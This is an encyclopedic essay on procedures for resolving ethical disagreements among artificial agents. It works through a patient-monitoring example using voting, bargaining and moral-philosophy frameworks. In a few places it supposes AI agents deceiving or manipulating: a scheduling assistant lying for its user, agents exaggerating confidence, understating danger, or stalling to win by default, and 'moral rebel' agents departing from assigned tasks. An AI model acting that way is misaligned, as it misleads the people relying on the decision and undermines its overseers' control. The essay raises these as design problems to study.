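# Procedures for Resolving Ethical Disagreements Among Artificial Agents

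## What artificial agents disagree about, and what a procedure must do

Artificial agents are software or robotic systems that perceive their surroundings, communicate, and act towards goals without step-by-step human instruction. Common examples are driving systems, drones, scheduling assistants and medical monitors. Many newer agents run on large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer commands in response to written instructions. Agents have an ethical disagreement when they reach opposite verdicts on whether an action is permissible, required or forbidden, as may happen when they work for different people. A procedure for resolving the disagreement is a rule that designers or operators set in advance for turning the conflicting verdicts into one decision, such as a vote or a standing order to call a human. Words like "judges" and "accepts" refer to the verdict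 that an agent's program returns and imply nothing about consciousness.

Ethical disagreement among artificial agents is a topic in machine ethics, the branch of AI research concerned with moral behaviour in machines. ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a project funded by the French national research agency, studied systems of many agents rather than single machines with hard-wired rules. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated washing machine repeats the same sequence every time, whereas an autonomous scouting robot has to adapt to terrain that its designers could not predict. According to the paper, a human operator supervises every autonomous system at some level, so even a dispute between two machines involves people.

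The project's longer report, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015), tied ethical conflict more closely to human beings by requiring several autonomous agents that could deprive at least one person of privacy or dignity. This definition suits medical monitoring but fits poorly with one of the project's examples, a trading agent whose owners want it to buy only ethical products. The wider definition above covers both cases.

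### Four places where conflict arises

Belloni and colleagues distinguished four kinds of ethical conflict: within one agent, between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, between an agent and a human operator or user, and between several agents, including humans. One incident can fit more than one of these categories.

Conflict can arise inside one agent. Suppose another car swerves into a self-driving car's lane, and the only escape is the neighbouring lane, where traffic is coming the other way. The estimated harm may be equal for both choices, but responsibility differs. The other driver causes the crash if the self-driving car keeps to its lane, whereas the self-driving car may cause one itself if it moves over. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) formally defines conflict among one agent's values. A moral problem is a triple M = (Ω, γ, s₀), where Ω is the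 set of values the agent should satisfy, γ describes what its actions do, and s₀ is the starting state. M is a moral conflict when, for every k, no k-plan π gives Sat(Ω, π, s₀, γ) = Ω, so every plan violates some value. The agent must then work out which subsets of Ω it can satisfy together, and choose among those subsets.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) recasts this inner conflict as one between an agent A and an imaginary agent E, whose goals are A's own moral and social obligations. A can always disregard E, because E cannot stop A from doing anything. The paper leaves open how often A may do so before it counts as misaligned. A real second agent can refuse, act first or call for help. A ranking of values may therefore be enough within one agent, but it is not enough for two agents whose rankings differ.

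ETHICAA's scheduling assistants, which negotiate meetings for their users, illustrate conflict between an agent and its system. Three users must agree on a time. One is unavailable at a certain hour and will tell the second user why, but not the third. Reaching a consensus requires openness, but the user wants discretion, so the designers have to decide whether the assistant may lie. A failing drone illustrates conflict between an agent and a human. The drone can crash only on a small village or on an outpost where the operator's relatives are. The operator can pick the site, leave the choice to the drone, or overrule the drone after it has chosen.

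### The monitoring case

In the project's fourth case study, a monitoring agent reports a diabetic patient's eating and health to a remote physician. The patient wants sweets for once and tells the agent so. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier, shorter version in which the system detects risky behaviour, the patient asks for privacy, and the question is whether the system should warn the physician.

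The same situation, with three artificial agents instead of one, can serve as a small test for procedures. A patient behaves dangerously and objects to disclosure. The agents can stay silent (S), ask the patient again (A) or warn the physician (W). One agent acts for the patient, one acts for the hospital, and a compliance agent checks the conduct of both. Their verdicts depend on two claims.

| Agent | Is the danger serious? | Would serious danger justify breaking confidence? | Warn the physician now? |
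|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital's agent | Not yet shown | Yes | No |
| Compliance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The patient's agent and the hospital's agent both oppose a warning, but for unrelated reasons. A worse blood-sugar reading could persuade the hospital's agent to support the warning but would not persuade the patient's agent.

None of the options is neutral. As Boissier and colleagues observed, the monitor is there to watch over the patient's health, and if it keeps quiet it takes on responsibility for the trouble that may follow. Belloni and colleagues listed four ways out: delaying the decision, searching for new data, giving up some goals, and delegating the decision to another agent. Asking again combines the first two, and it helps only while there is time to wait for an answer.

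### Facts, principles, goals and authority

Disagreements also differ in subject, and the subject largely determines the remedy. Boissier and colleagues illustrate a dispute over facts with two agents that control an aircraft's altitude. Both want to fly at 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so one descends and the other climbs. A better altimeter or a look at each other's readings would help them more than a vote. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019) describes such an exchange of information in stages. The agents first share observations. If that fails to give them a workable strategy, they reveal parts of their plans, then state their goals and ask each other to respect them. They weigh the goals only if the goals conflict, and then adopt the most valuable set for which a joint strategy exists. Many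 conflicts should be resolved before that last stage, since some exist only in the agents' beliefs and a joint solution was already available. The agents must disclose information, though, which is a serious drawback in the monitoring case because the evidence the hospital's agent lacks may be the very information the patient wants kept private.

Disputes over moral principles survive full agreement on the facts. Three families of ethical theory recur in the literature:

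- Consequentialist ethics holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences.
- Duty-based (deontological) ethics holds that some acts are obligatory or forbidden whatever good or harm comes of them in the particular case.
- Contractualist ethics holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.

Artificial agents can easily disagree about ethics. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) imagines a "moral council" inside a machine, in which each stakeholder (a person or body) has an avatar agent that represents its interests or norms, and the stakeholders may follow different theories. Knowing which theory an agent follows is also not enough to predict its behaviour. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares an agent that pursues its assigned task without considering moral obligations with four designs that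 may depart from the task on moral grounds. Two of the four combined utilitarian reasoning with duties, but they behaved quite differently because one also tried to preserve its commitment to the task.

More data will not resolve a disagreement of this kind. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) argues that the question of which values should come first may have no ultimate answer. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) starts from the same worry and concludes that, on value-laden questions, disagreement between language-model agents can be information worth keeping. It classifies the agents' state by whether their reasoning is similar and whether their conclusions agree, and attaches rules on whether to decide, inquire further or escalate. The patient's agent and the hospital's agent would be classed as in divergent agreement because they reach the same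 conclusion through different reasoning, a difference that a system recording only their conclusions would miss.

Agents' goals can conflict even when their principles don't, because an agent may pursue an aim that its operator assigned without holding any view on its merits. In the altitude example, both agents might know that the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, while one has orders to climb to 6,000 and the other to descend to 2,000. Agents that run on Claude, Anthropic's language model, can conflict in a similar way if two users give them incompatible instructions. Argument is unlikely to settle such conflicts, but the agents can look for a compromise, or the people who set the goals can revise them. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) compares two-party negotiation, structured mediation and procedural deconfliction on a power grid, for language-model agents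 that may not fully disclose their objectives. Its measures include how far each outcome is from the best one for each agent.

Boissier and colleagues define an agent's authority over a resource or task as the ability to control it to another agent's detriment. Under cooperative sharing, each agent waits its turn, while under exclusionary sharing, one may interrupt the other. If both may interrupt and no rule limits them, control can swing back and forth, which Boissier and colleagues call authority oscillation. A vote cannot stop this when the agents disagree about who may vote. Someone must decide beforehand whose authority ranks higher, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for builders, recommends either explicit priority rules or a separate agent that only arbitrates. Authority can be in doubt even within one agent. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*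 (2026) examines contradictions between an agent's stored memories and its files of standard procedures, and lists conflicts over permission separately from conflicts over facts.

The boundaries between these kinds of disagreement are less clear than the aircraft examples suggest. In the monitoring case, "serious" is partly a medical estimate and partly a view about how much risk a patient may run, and the amount of proof the hospital's agent should demand depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Some theorists reduce every conflict to a conflict of goals. Boissier and colleagues describe how adding the goal that all agents should hold coherent beliefs turns a factual dispute into a clash of goals. But this reduction hides the difference between factual disputes and other conflicts, which a designer needs in order to decide whether to send for a measurement or a mediator.

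### Families of procedure

Designers could try to remove disagreement before any agent runs. Rakow and colleagues favour much of this: they would simulate conflicts during development, show them to stakeholders, and specify the conditions under which a vehicle may follow its ranking of values and those under which it must hand over control. *The Jiminy Advisor* accepts that developers can merge stakeholders' concerns by hand into one theory for a simple machine, and holds that they cannot do so for one that has to make moral decisions of its own. Systems that agents from different makers can join and leave pose a further difficulty, since nobody designed the whole. Some disputes will therefore arise in operation, and the procedures for them fall into six families:

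- Aggregation combines the agents' rankings, scores or yes-no judgements by a mathematical rule, such as a majority vote.
- Bargaining lets the agents trade concessions until all accept one outcome. It needs a fallback point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.
- Argument requires the agents to state reasons and objections, and a rule then works out which of the arguments can stand together.
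- Adjudication gives the agents' reports or arguments to another agent, the adjudicator, which issues the decision.
- A review body is a standing group with authority to approve, change or forbid the actions that agents submit to it, much as research ethics committees do with studies on human subjects.
- Escalation passes an unresolved dispute to a higher authority, usually a human. The physician might settle the question of disclosure while the monitor keeps running, or might take over the monitoring as well; Rakow and colleagues call the first delegation and the second transfer.

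Working systems can combine these, for instance with a debate before a judge and a human on call.

### What a procedure should deliver

In 2014, Belloni and colleagues proposed three measures for their own framework: the proportion of known conflicts a system detects, how far it strays from its goal and which principles it violates after handling a conflict, and how well human experts think it explains its decisions. These are sensible tests of one system, but a procedure that binds agents working for different parties must meet further demands.

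A procedure must reach a decision in time, so it needs a deadline and a default. Boissier and colleagues allow that agents need not resolve every conflict and should sometimes maintain one, but in the monitoring case an open-ended discussion amounts to option S.

A procedure should also give reasons, which a vote count alone does not provide. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, argue that handling a norm conflict acceptably requires understanding why the norms apply and why breaking one of them was right. A physician who receives a warning will want that explanation, and the patient will want it more.

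A consistent procedure decides similar cases the same way and reaches decisions that fit the reasons given for them. This is harder with language-model agents. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* reports that changing the prompt can significantly alter the order in which a model appears to rank values, so the same dispute might end differently if it were worded differently. Rakow and colleagues suggest judging a traffic agent over the long run, for example by whether environmental concerns outrank efficiency for more than half the distance it drives. Such a standard is much less attractive for medical confidentiality, because each patient has a claim to proper treatment.

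Resistance to manipulation matters because the agents represent parties with different interests. The patient's agent could understate the danger, or the hospital could gain a vote by adding a second agent. According to Boissier and colleagues, reputation systems, in which agents rate one another's past conduct, handle a single malicious agent well but are vulnerable to coalitions. Adjudicators can also be biased. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains language models to deliberate over conflicts of values, uses other language models to judge their agreement and acknowledges that a judge's biases may affect the result.

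Finally, the people affected should be able to accept the outcome, though philosophers dispute whether a procedure should aim at acceptance or at the right answer. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes an agent that uses a system of shared values to compare other parties' preferences with its own, and looks for a solution that all the agents find acceptable. This does not settle how well each agent represents its principal. The patient is not one of the three agents, and the agent representing the patient may have misread what the patient wants.

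## Philosophical arguments about the principles a procedure should use

### Truth or acceptance

Pamela Robinson, a philosopher at the Australian National University, explains in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) why moral disagreement is harder to handle than a dispute over facts, which evidence can settle, or a conflict of goals, which compromise can settle. If there are moral facts, one party to a moral dispute may be wrong, but everyone still has to live with the decision. She first presented the problem as a two-way choice on a conference poster with the same title, where she asked whether a system whose decisions affect people who disagree about morality should aim at the moral truth or at something they can all accept.

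The 2023 paper sorts the possible solutions into three kinds. Moral solutions apply a theory or principle and largely ignore who believes what. Compromise solutions apply a method for finding a fair outcome, such as a vote, to the conflicting views. Epistemic solutions treat the views as evidence about what is right. Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest because a designer may pick the wrong theory, or may never get started if they wait for everyone to agree on one.

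The case for acceptance is partly practical. Robinson cites the researchers behind the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about unavoidable crashes, who argued that an ethicists' solution for self-driving cars would be useless if citizens rejected it and would not ride in the cars. Another argument is that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them, and that a programmer has no special right to impose a view on everyone else.

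The argument for aiming at truth rather than acceptance is that people can accept things that are wrong, especially when somebody else suffers the consequences. Robinson also doubts that the wisdom of crowds extends to morality, since a vote on ethics may be no more reliable than a vote on physics, which would yield "folk physics".

The monitoring case illustrates both mistakes. If the designers aim at acceptance, the three agents will probably settle on asking the patient again, because neither opponent of the warning has much reason to object. If the patient is by then too unwell to answer, that decision lets the patient come to harm. If the designers aim at truth instead, the system may assign high confidence to the compliance agent's view and warn the physician. The patient may then switch the monitor off, and other patients who hear about it may do the same, which could leave them all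 less safe even if the verdict was correct.

Robinson does not think these considerations favour one side. An epistemic solution can give everyone's views equal weight, so people may accept it as readily as a vote, and a vote does not guarantee that the losers will accept the result. She proposes choosing the design with the least moral risk, which combines the chance of making a moral mistake with what one stands to lose. An option that every plausible theory permits carries little moral risk. The comparison depends on details such as the quality of the information. A vote inferred from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than a system that learns from the considered views of moral philosophers, but a vote based on better information could be less risky. The proposal's weakness is that nobody can estimate a moral loss without some prior view of what matters, and people disagree about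 that too.

Robinson imagines one system serving many people who disagree. When the agents themselves disagree on other people's behalf, the choice between seeking truth and seeking acceptance also affects how much weight an agent's objection should get. If developers built the patient's agent to protect privacy, it would object to disclosure whether or not disclosure was right, so its objection is poor evidence of the moral truth. An epistemic procedure should therefore discount the objection, but a compromise procedure should not, because the patient's interest in privacy counts even when the objection is predictable.

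### What five philosophical grounds would require

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looks for a reasonable method of deciding between competing interests. He sets aside how many people would go along with the method, which puts him on the truth side of Robinson's choice. He first defines competent judges as people who are normally intelligent, know the facts of the case, reason with an open mind, watch for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then selects these judges' considered judgements. The conflict must be real rather than hypothetical, everyone concerned must have had a fair hearing, and the judge must feel certain and have nothing to gain or fear from the decision. Judges must also decide without consciously applying an ethical theory, because Rawls wants to use their judgements to test theories. Finally,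 he looks for an "explication", a set of principles that would lead any competent person to the same judgements, case by case.

The three monitoring agents could not serve as Rawls's judges, because two of them are advocates and an agent that works by applying coded principles fails the last requirement. Their disagreement is also an obstacle, since Rawls counts none of the judgements if a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know. Under his method, the designers would instead draw principles from cases on which experienced clinicians agree, such as a patient found unconscious, and the agents would apply those principles. This helps with disputes that resemble settled ones and much less with new ones. The judges must have no stake in the case, but they must have lived human lives, because part of their competence comes from having experienced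 the goods in question. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire from the start than a method designed for objectivity should have allowed. A designer's outlook can influence the method, for instance, through the list of traits that make a judge competent, since a strict religious community might leave out open-mindedness.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) develops the contractualist test of reasonable rejection. To apply it, one compares the strongest complaint any one person could make against a principle with the strongest complaint against the alternatives. Scanlon does not add up complaints across people, so a hospital could not strengthen an objection by having ten agents raise it.

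Suppose the choice is between "never disclose" and "disclose whenever the danger is serious". A person whose low blood sugar has clouded their judgement has a strong objection to the first principle, as does a clear-headed adult who understands the risk to the second. A third principle answers both objections: keep the confidence while the patient can understand the question, and warn if the danger is serious and the patient cannot understand it. The agents would therefore ask the patient again, and warn the physician if the reply was confused or never came. Others might draw the line elsewhere, because the test relies on a judgement of what is reasonable. The test also assumes that the parties have lives of their own. Scanlon allows trustees to object on behalf of those who cannot speak for themselves, and the patient's agent could act as a trustee, but it could not reject a principle on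 the ground that its own task would fail.

Under Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, from *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as participants in a practical discussion. Anyone able to speak and act may join, question any claim and express their needs, and nobody may coerce anyone else. Habermas wanted actual discussion rather than one person's reasoning, because people often misjudge how others see their own interests. Agreement among the three agents would therefore not validate a rule on disclosure, since the patient and the physician took no part. The agents would need to bring the patient in, ideally before the monitoring starts, when patient, physician and hospital can argue about the rule without an emergency. The agents could then apply the agreed rule. Participants can also come to see their own needs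 differently as they argue. An agent with fixed instructions can pass on the patient's reasons, but it has no authority to revise the patient's views on their behalf.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts from self-interest. Rational people accept moral constraints because they do better with them than without them, and the right terms are those they would reach in a bargain. Gauthier measures what each side gives up as a relative concession:

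(best − offer) / (best − fallback)

Here "best" is the most the party could hope to get from an agreement, "offer" is what it gets from the proposal on the table, and "fallback" is what it gets if the talks fail. The parties should choose the outcome whose largest relative concession is smallest. Suppose the hospital withdraws the monitor if there is no agreement, and both sides value that at 0. With invented values for the rest, the bargain looks like this:

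| Option | Value to patient | Value to hospital | Patient's concession | Hospital's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask again | 8 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Warn the physician | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Gauthier's theory selects asking again, because the largest concession it requires is only 0.2. But if the monitor keeps running silently when the talks fail, the patient's fallback is already 10 and the patient has no reason to concede anything. Gauthier limits this kind of advantage by ruling out fallbacks that one party improved by making the other worse off, so the hospital could not threaten to publish the patient's records. The agents negotiate on behalf of the patient and the hospital, who are the actual bargainers. The compliance agent is not a bargainer because it has nothing to gain or lose. The theory disadvantages dependent people, because a very ill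 patient who needs the monitor has a poor fallback and must concede more.

A utilitarian procedure gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing and picks the option with the highest expected total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, David Hume used an impartial standpoint to explain why people's moral judgements agree, and later philosophers used such standpoints to justify moral rules. In the monitor's case, let *p* be the probability that the danger is serious, *H* the harm a warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of breaking confidence, including the distrust that follows. If the only choice is between warning and silence, the agents should warn when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is 40 and *C* is 5, a probability above one in eight is enough, so the hospital's agent could no longer insist on proof. Asking again is worthwhile only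 if the answer might change the decision and its expected benefit is greater than the harm caused by the delay.

This justification suits representatives better than the other justifications do, because the agents only supply estimates and need no interests of their own. The usual objection is that confidentiality matters only for its effects, so a breach nobody discovers does almost no harm. Robinson discusses Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should be consequentialist because, without self-awareness, they have no use for virtue or for rules with very bad consequences. She replies that even people who agreed with Russell would probably disagree about which version of consequentialism to build.

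### The analogy with one undecided mind

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a problem much like that of a group whose members each believe a different one. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends a rule for such a person called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, multiply the value it has under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, add the results, and take the option with the highest total. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a version that also covers uncertainty about facts:

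u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here *a* is an action, *c* a possible state of the world, *v* a moral view that assigns values to actions, and Pr(*c*, *v*) the probability that *c* is the actual state and *v* is the correct view.

A single mind could turn the three agents' opinions into probabilities. Two of the three think the danger is serious, and two of the three think that serious danger would justify a warning. If the two questions are independent, the probability that a warning is right is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so a warning is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrongful warning does 10 units of harm and a wrongful silence does 30, the expected harm is about 5.6 for warning and 13.3 for silence. The mind would therefore warn, although two of the three agents opposed it. It would do so whenever a wrongful silence was more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful warning.

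The sum works only if the theories measure value on a common scale. A duty-based theory may rank breaking a promise below keeping it but provide no measure of how much worse it is in units a utilitarian could use. When theories only rank the options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord treat them as voters and weight their votes by confidence. Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament in 2009, which Toby Newberry and Ord developed in 2021, that uses bargaining instead of a common scale. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and trade votes. They act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives a majority a reason to bargain with minorities. For example, delegates for strict confidentiality might accept warnings in emergencies if other delegates accept silence about sweets.

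The weights in this parliament would mean something different if its members were real agents instead of moral theories in one mind. A theory loses seats as it becomes less credible, but a patient's claim to a hearing does not shrink because the hospital has grown confident that the patient is wrong. An outvoted patient may also lose privacy or treatment, a kind of harm that a theory cannot suffer.

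Agents with different employers also have reason to exaggerate their confidence, whereas a person has little reason to lie to themselves about theirs. The compliance agent could report that silence is a thousand times worse than disclosure and dominate the sum. The agents' opinions are also not independent readings of the moral truth, especially if all three run on the same language model. The one-mind theory is therefore most useful inside a single adjudicator that has heard everyone and remains unsure. Even there, as Robinson notes, the designers must decide what counts as moral evidence, and people agree about that far less than they agree about evidence for ordinary facts.

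### Whether aggregation avoids ethical theory

Aggregation seems to let designers avoid choosing a moral theory. They collect people's views, combine them by a rule, and build agents that follow the result. Critics have linked the hope of avoiding this choice to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Baum and Slavkovik, for instance, argue that combining people's views cannot avoid deep moral commitments, and they name the paper as one they disagree with.

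Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, should guide developers who train language models on conflicting human feedback. These developers already aggregate preferences, usually without noticing, when they fit one scoring model to many people's ratings. Conitzer and colleagues propose using an explicit rule instead, which they expect to make the system fairer, more accurate on questions of fact, and more widely supported. They leave open who should give feedback, whether everyone's should count equally, and whether the democratic norms that govern voting apply to AI at all. They also consider an arrangement in which ethical principles serve as the voters. Their dispute with Baum and Slavkovik is mostly one of emphasis. The attitude the critics have in mind is closer to what Seth Baum (2020), in *Social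 Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the abstention justification, under which designers pass the ethics on to society to avoid thinking about it themselves.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that this cannot work because society has no single aggregate view. The aggregate view depends on three choices that the designers must make before the system starts.

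Standing is the choice of whose views count. If a self-driving car learns its driving style from its passengers, the people exposed to its pollution have no standing. Baum cites a study in which programming alone changed energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent. If artificial agents had standing, their owners could copy them until they outvoted everybody else. In the monitoring case, designers must decide whether the compliance agent has a vote and whether the patient's family does.

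Measurement is the choice of how to find out what somebody's view is. Baum refers to a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all, and much of the spread seemed to come from the method of measurement. People's behaviour also does not always match the views they state. An environmentalist who drives fast may seem to hold a different view when judged by her driving than when she answers a questionnaire. Similarly, the patient may have signed a form permitting warnings but now be refusing one, and the patient's agent has to decide which view to report.

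Aggregation, in Baum's narrower sense, is the choice of rule. An example from Conitzer and colleagues makes the point well. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under a different respectable rule. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest result, A over B, and B wins. With the three monitoring agents, even majority voting gives two answers. A vote on the verdict goes two to one against warning, but separate votes on the two underlying claims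 each go two to one in favour, which supports a warning.

Baum and Slavkovik find the same choices inside a single agent's reasoning. Their example is a content moderator deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the news photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Leaving the picture up has two moral features for it and one against, while removing it has one for and one against. If an option needs two favourable features, only leaving the picture up is permitted. If a single unfavourable feature is enough for a veto, both options are forbidden. They also revive a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, under which some matters belong to a particular person whatever the majority prefers. A patient could claim that the disclosure of medical facts is such a matter, but Baum and Slavkovik also suggest that a doctor's role may justify the power to block a decision.

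The non-neutrality argument is sound, but it does not establish Seth Baum's conclusion that it strengthens the case for programming a fixed ethical view. As he acknowledges, fixed views face similar questions, such as whether future generations count, so the argument is an objection to both approaches. Baum and Slavkovik draw the more modest conclusion that designers should state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge. By 2026 specialists in social choice were describing their task similarly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents alignment as a search for fair principles for handling the diversity of people's values.

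Most people accept some moral choices, such as counting each patient once, and the main danger is in hiding that a choice has been made. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises later work in which Seth Baum examines attempts to bias the values that a system collects, and argues that telling acceptable influence from abuse requires ethics. Schuster and Kilov (2025) go further in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, contending that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions for models all fail on both of Robinson's aims. Where reasonable people disagree, they argue, these methods provide neither good enough grounds for believing the system's moral outputs nor political legitimacy for imposing them.

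### Disagreement about the procedure

The agents may also disagree about how to settle their disagreement. The patient's agent can predict that a vote on the verdict will block the warning, and the compliance agent can predict that votes on the two claims will support it. Each therefore has a reason to propose the rule under which it wins.

Robinson illustrates the regress with a dispute over seat belts. People disagree about whether to require them, and when the system prepares to hold a vote, they disagree about whether voting is the right method. The system might treat this second dispute as a question of evidence about methods, conclude that voting is best, hold the vote, and adopt a small fine for not wearing a seat belt. But somebody had to decide that evidence would settle the second dispute, and people could contest that decision too. Robinson concludes that the system has to start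 somewhere, because no procedure can rest entirely on uncontested assumptions.

Unanimous agreement on the rule is one possible starting point. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that majority rule itself presupposes unanimity on at least one occasion. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained that people can all favour a rule under which they will sometimes lose if they don't know which side of future disputes they will be on. Designers could therefore have the parties choose a rule before the monitor is switched on. This fails once the dispute has begun and each agent can predict who would win under each rule. It also leaves out agents that join later. Unanimity among agents is easy to produce, since copies of one model may all agree to a rule even if no patient has ever seen it. Requiring unanimity also lets a party that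 likes the present state preserve it by refusing every proposal.

A default takes effect when the agents fail to reach a decision, so it does not need anyone's agreement. Baum and Slavkovik list three defaults for an agent that finds no permissible option: take the least objectionable one, ask a human, or defer action. They treat the choice among these as a moral matter, and the monitoring case supports this. The patient's agent can win by stalling if the default is silence, and the compliance agent can do the same if the default is a warning. Asking again carries the least moral risk for the first few minutes, since it neither breaks a confidence nor abandons the patient. After that, the monitor must either warn or stay silent, so the default will favor one of the two agents.

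An external authority, such as a hospital policy, a court or a person on call, can end the dispute whether or not the agents agree. Robinson cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander on the benefits of authoritative settlement, which helps people cooperate, reduces error and spares them from deciding afresh each time. But an authority can be wrong, and the patient and the hospital may each claim authority. If the agents in the monitoring case ask the patient's physician whether to tell the physician, they disclose what the patient wanted to hide. They have to ask somebody else, such as a nurse outside the treatment team who is bound to confidentiality.

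The regress stops for the agents because they must obey the nurse. It continues among the people because the patient may deny that the hospital had any right to appoint the nurse. An authority that the patient accepted before the monitoring began is much harder to dispute, so early agreement and outside authority work better together than separately. The agents still need a default for the minutes before the nurse answers, and the patient should know what it is when agreeing to the monitor.

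## Theorems on voting, pooled judgement and bargaining

Even if the patient and the hospital agree on a voting rule before the monitoring starts, the rule may fail to settle the dispute. Social choice theorists have proved which combinations of properties a voting rule can have. Their theorems hold for software as much as for people, because they concern only the votes that go in and the decision that comes out. To apply them to the monitoring case, suppose the agents rank staying silent (S), asking again (A) and warning the physician (W) as follows:

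| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | S | A | W |
| Hospital's agent | A | W | S |
| Compliance agent | W | S | A |

The hospital's agent wants to ask first instead of warning immediately, but it would rather warn than stay silent. The compliance agent ranks asking last because it judges that a repeated question pressures the patient and takes time without protecting anyone.

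### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose the agents vote on the options two at a time. Silence beats asking with votes from the patient's agent and the compliance agent. Asking beats warning with votes from the patient's agent and the hospital's agent. Warning beats silence with votes from the hospital's agent and the compliance agent. Whichever option the system adopts, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

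A knockout vote would produce a winner, but it would hide the cycle. If the agents first choose between silence and asking, silence wins that round and then loses to warning. If they start with asking and warning, silence wins the vote, and if they start with warning and silence, asking wins. The option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

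Cycles are uncommon when three agents rank three options. The agents can do this without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 of these, about 6 per cent, produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the proportion rises with the number of voters and options, although it can be much lower if voters' preferences are even slightly non-random.

With only two options, majority rule cannot produce a cycle, and it has a strong justification. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction, so that one changed vote breaks a tie. A hospital that required a unanimous vote before any warning would treat the options unequally, but it might defend this as a presumption in favour of confidentiality, much as criminal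 courts presume innocence.

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better than majority voting when there are more options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, he imposed five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
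- Social ordering: the rule always returns a ranking from best to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on where they put a third.

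Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Any voting rule for the monitoring agents therefore violates at least one condition, and a designer can only choose which. Pairwise majority voting violates social ordering, as the cycle shows. The Borda count violates independence. It first gives all three options 3 points. If the hospital's agent then swaps its two lower choices, so that it ranks asking first, silence second and warning third, silence rises to 4 points and wins, while asking stays at 3. The group ranking of silence and asking has changed even though no agent changed its own ranking of the two.

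Relaxing the social ordering condition does not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a set of voters who prevail when they agree and who can each veto a strict preference that goes against their own. The three monitoring agents disagree about every pair of options, so if all three had this veto, every pair would be tied.

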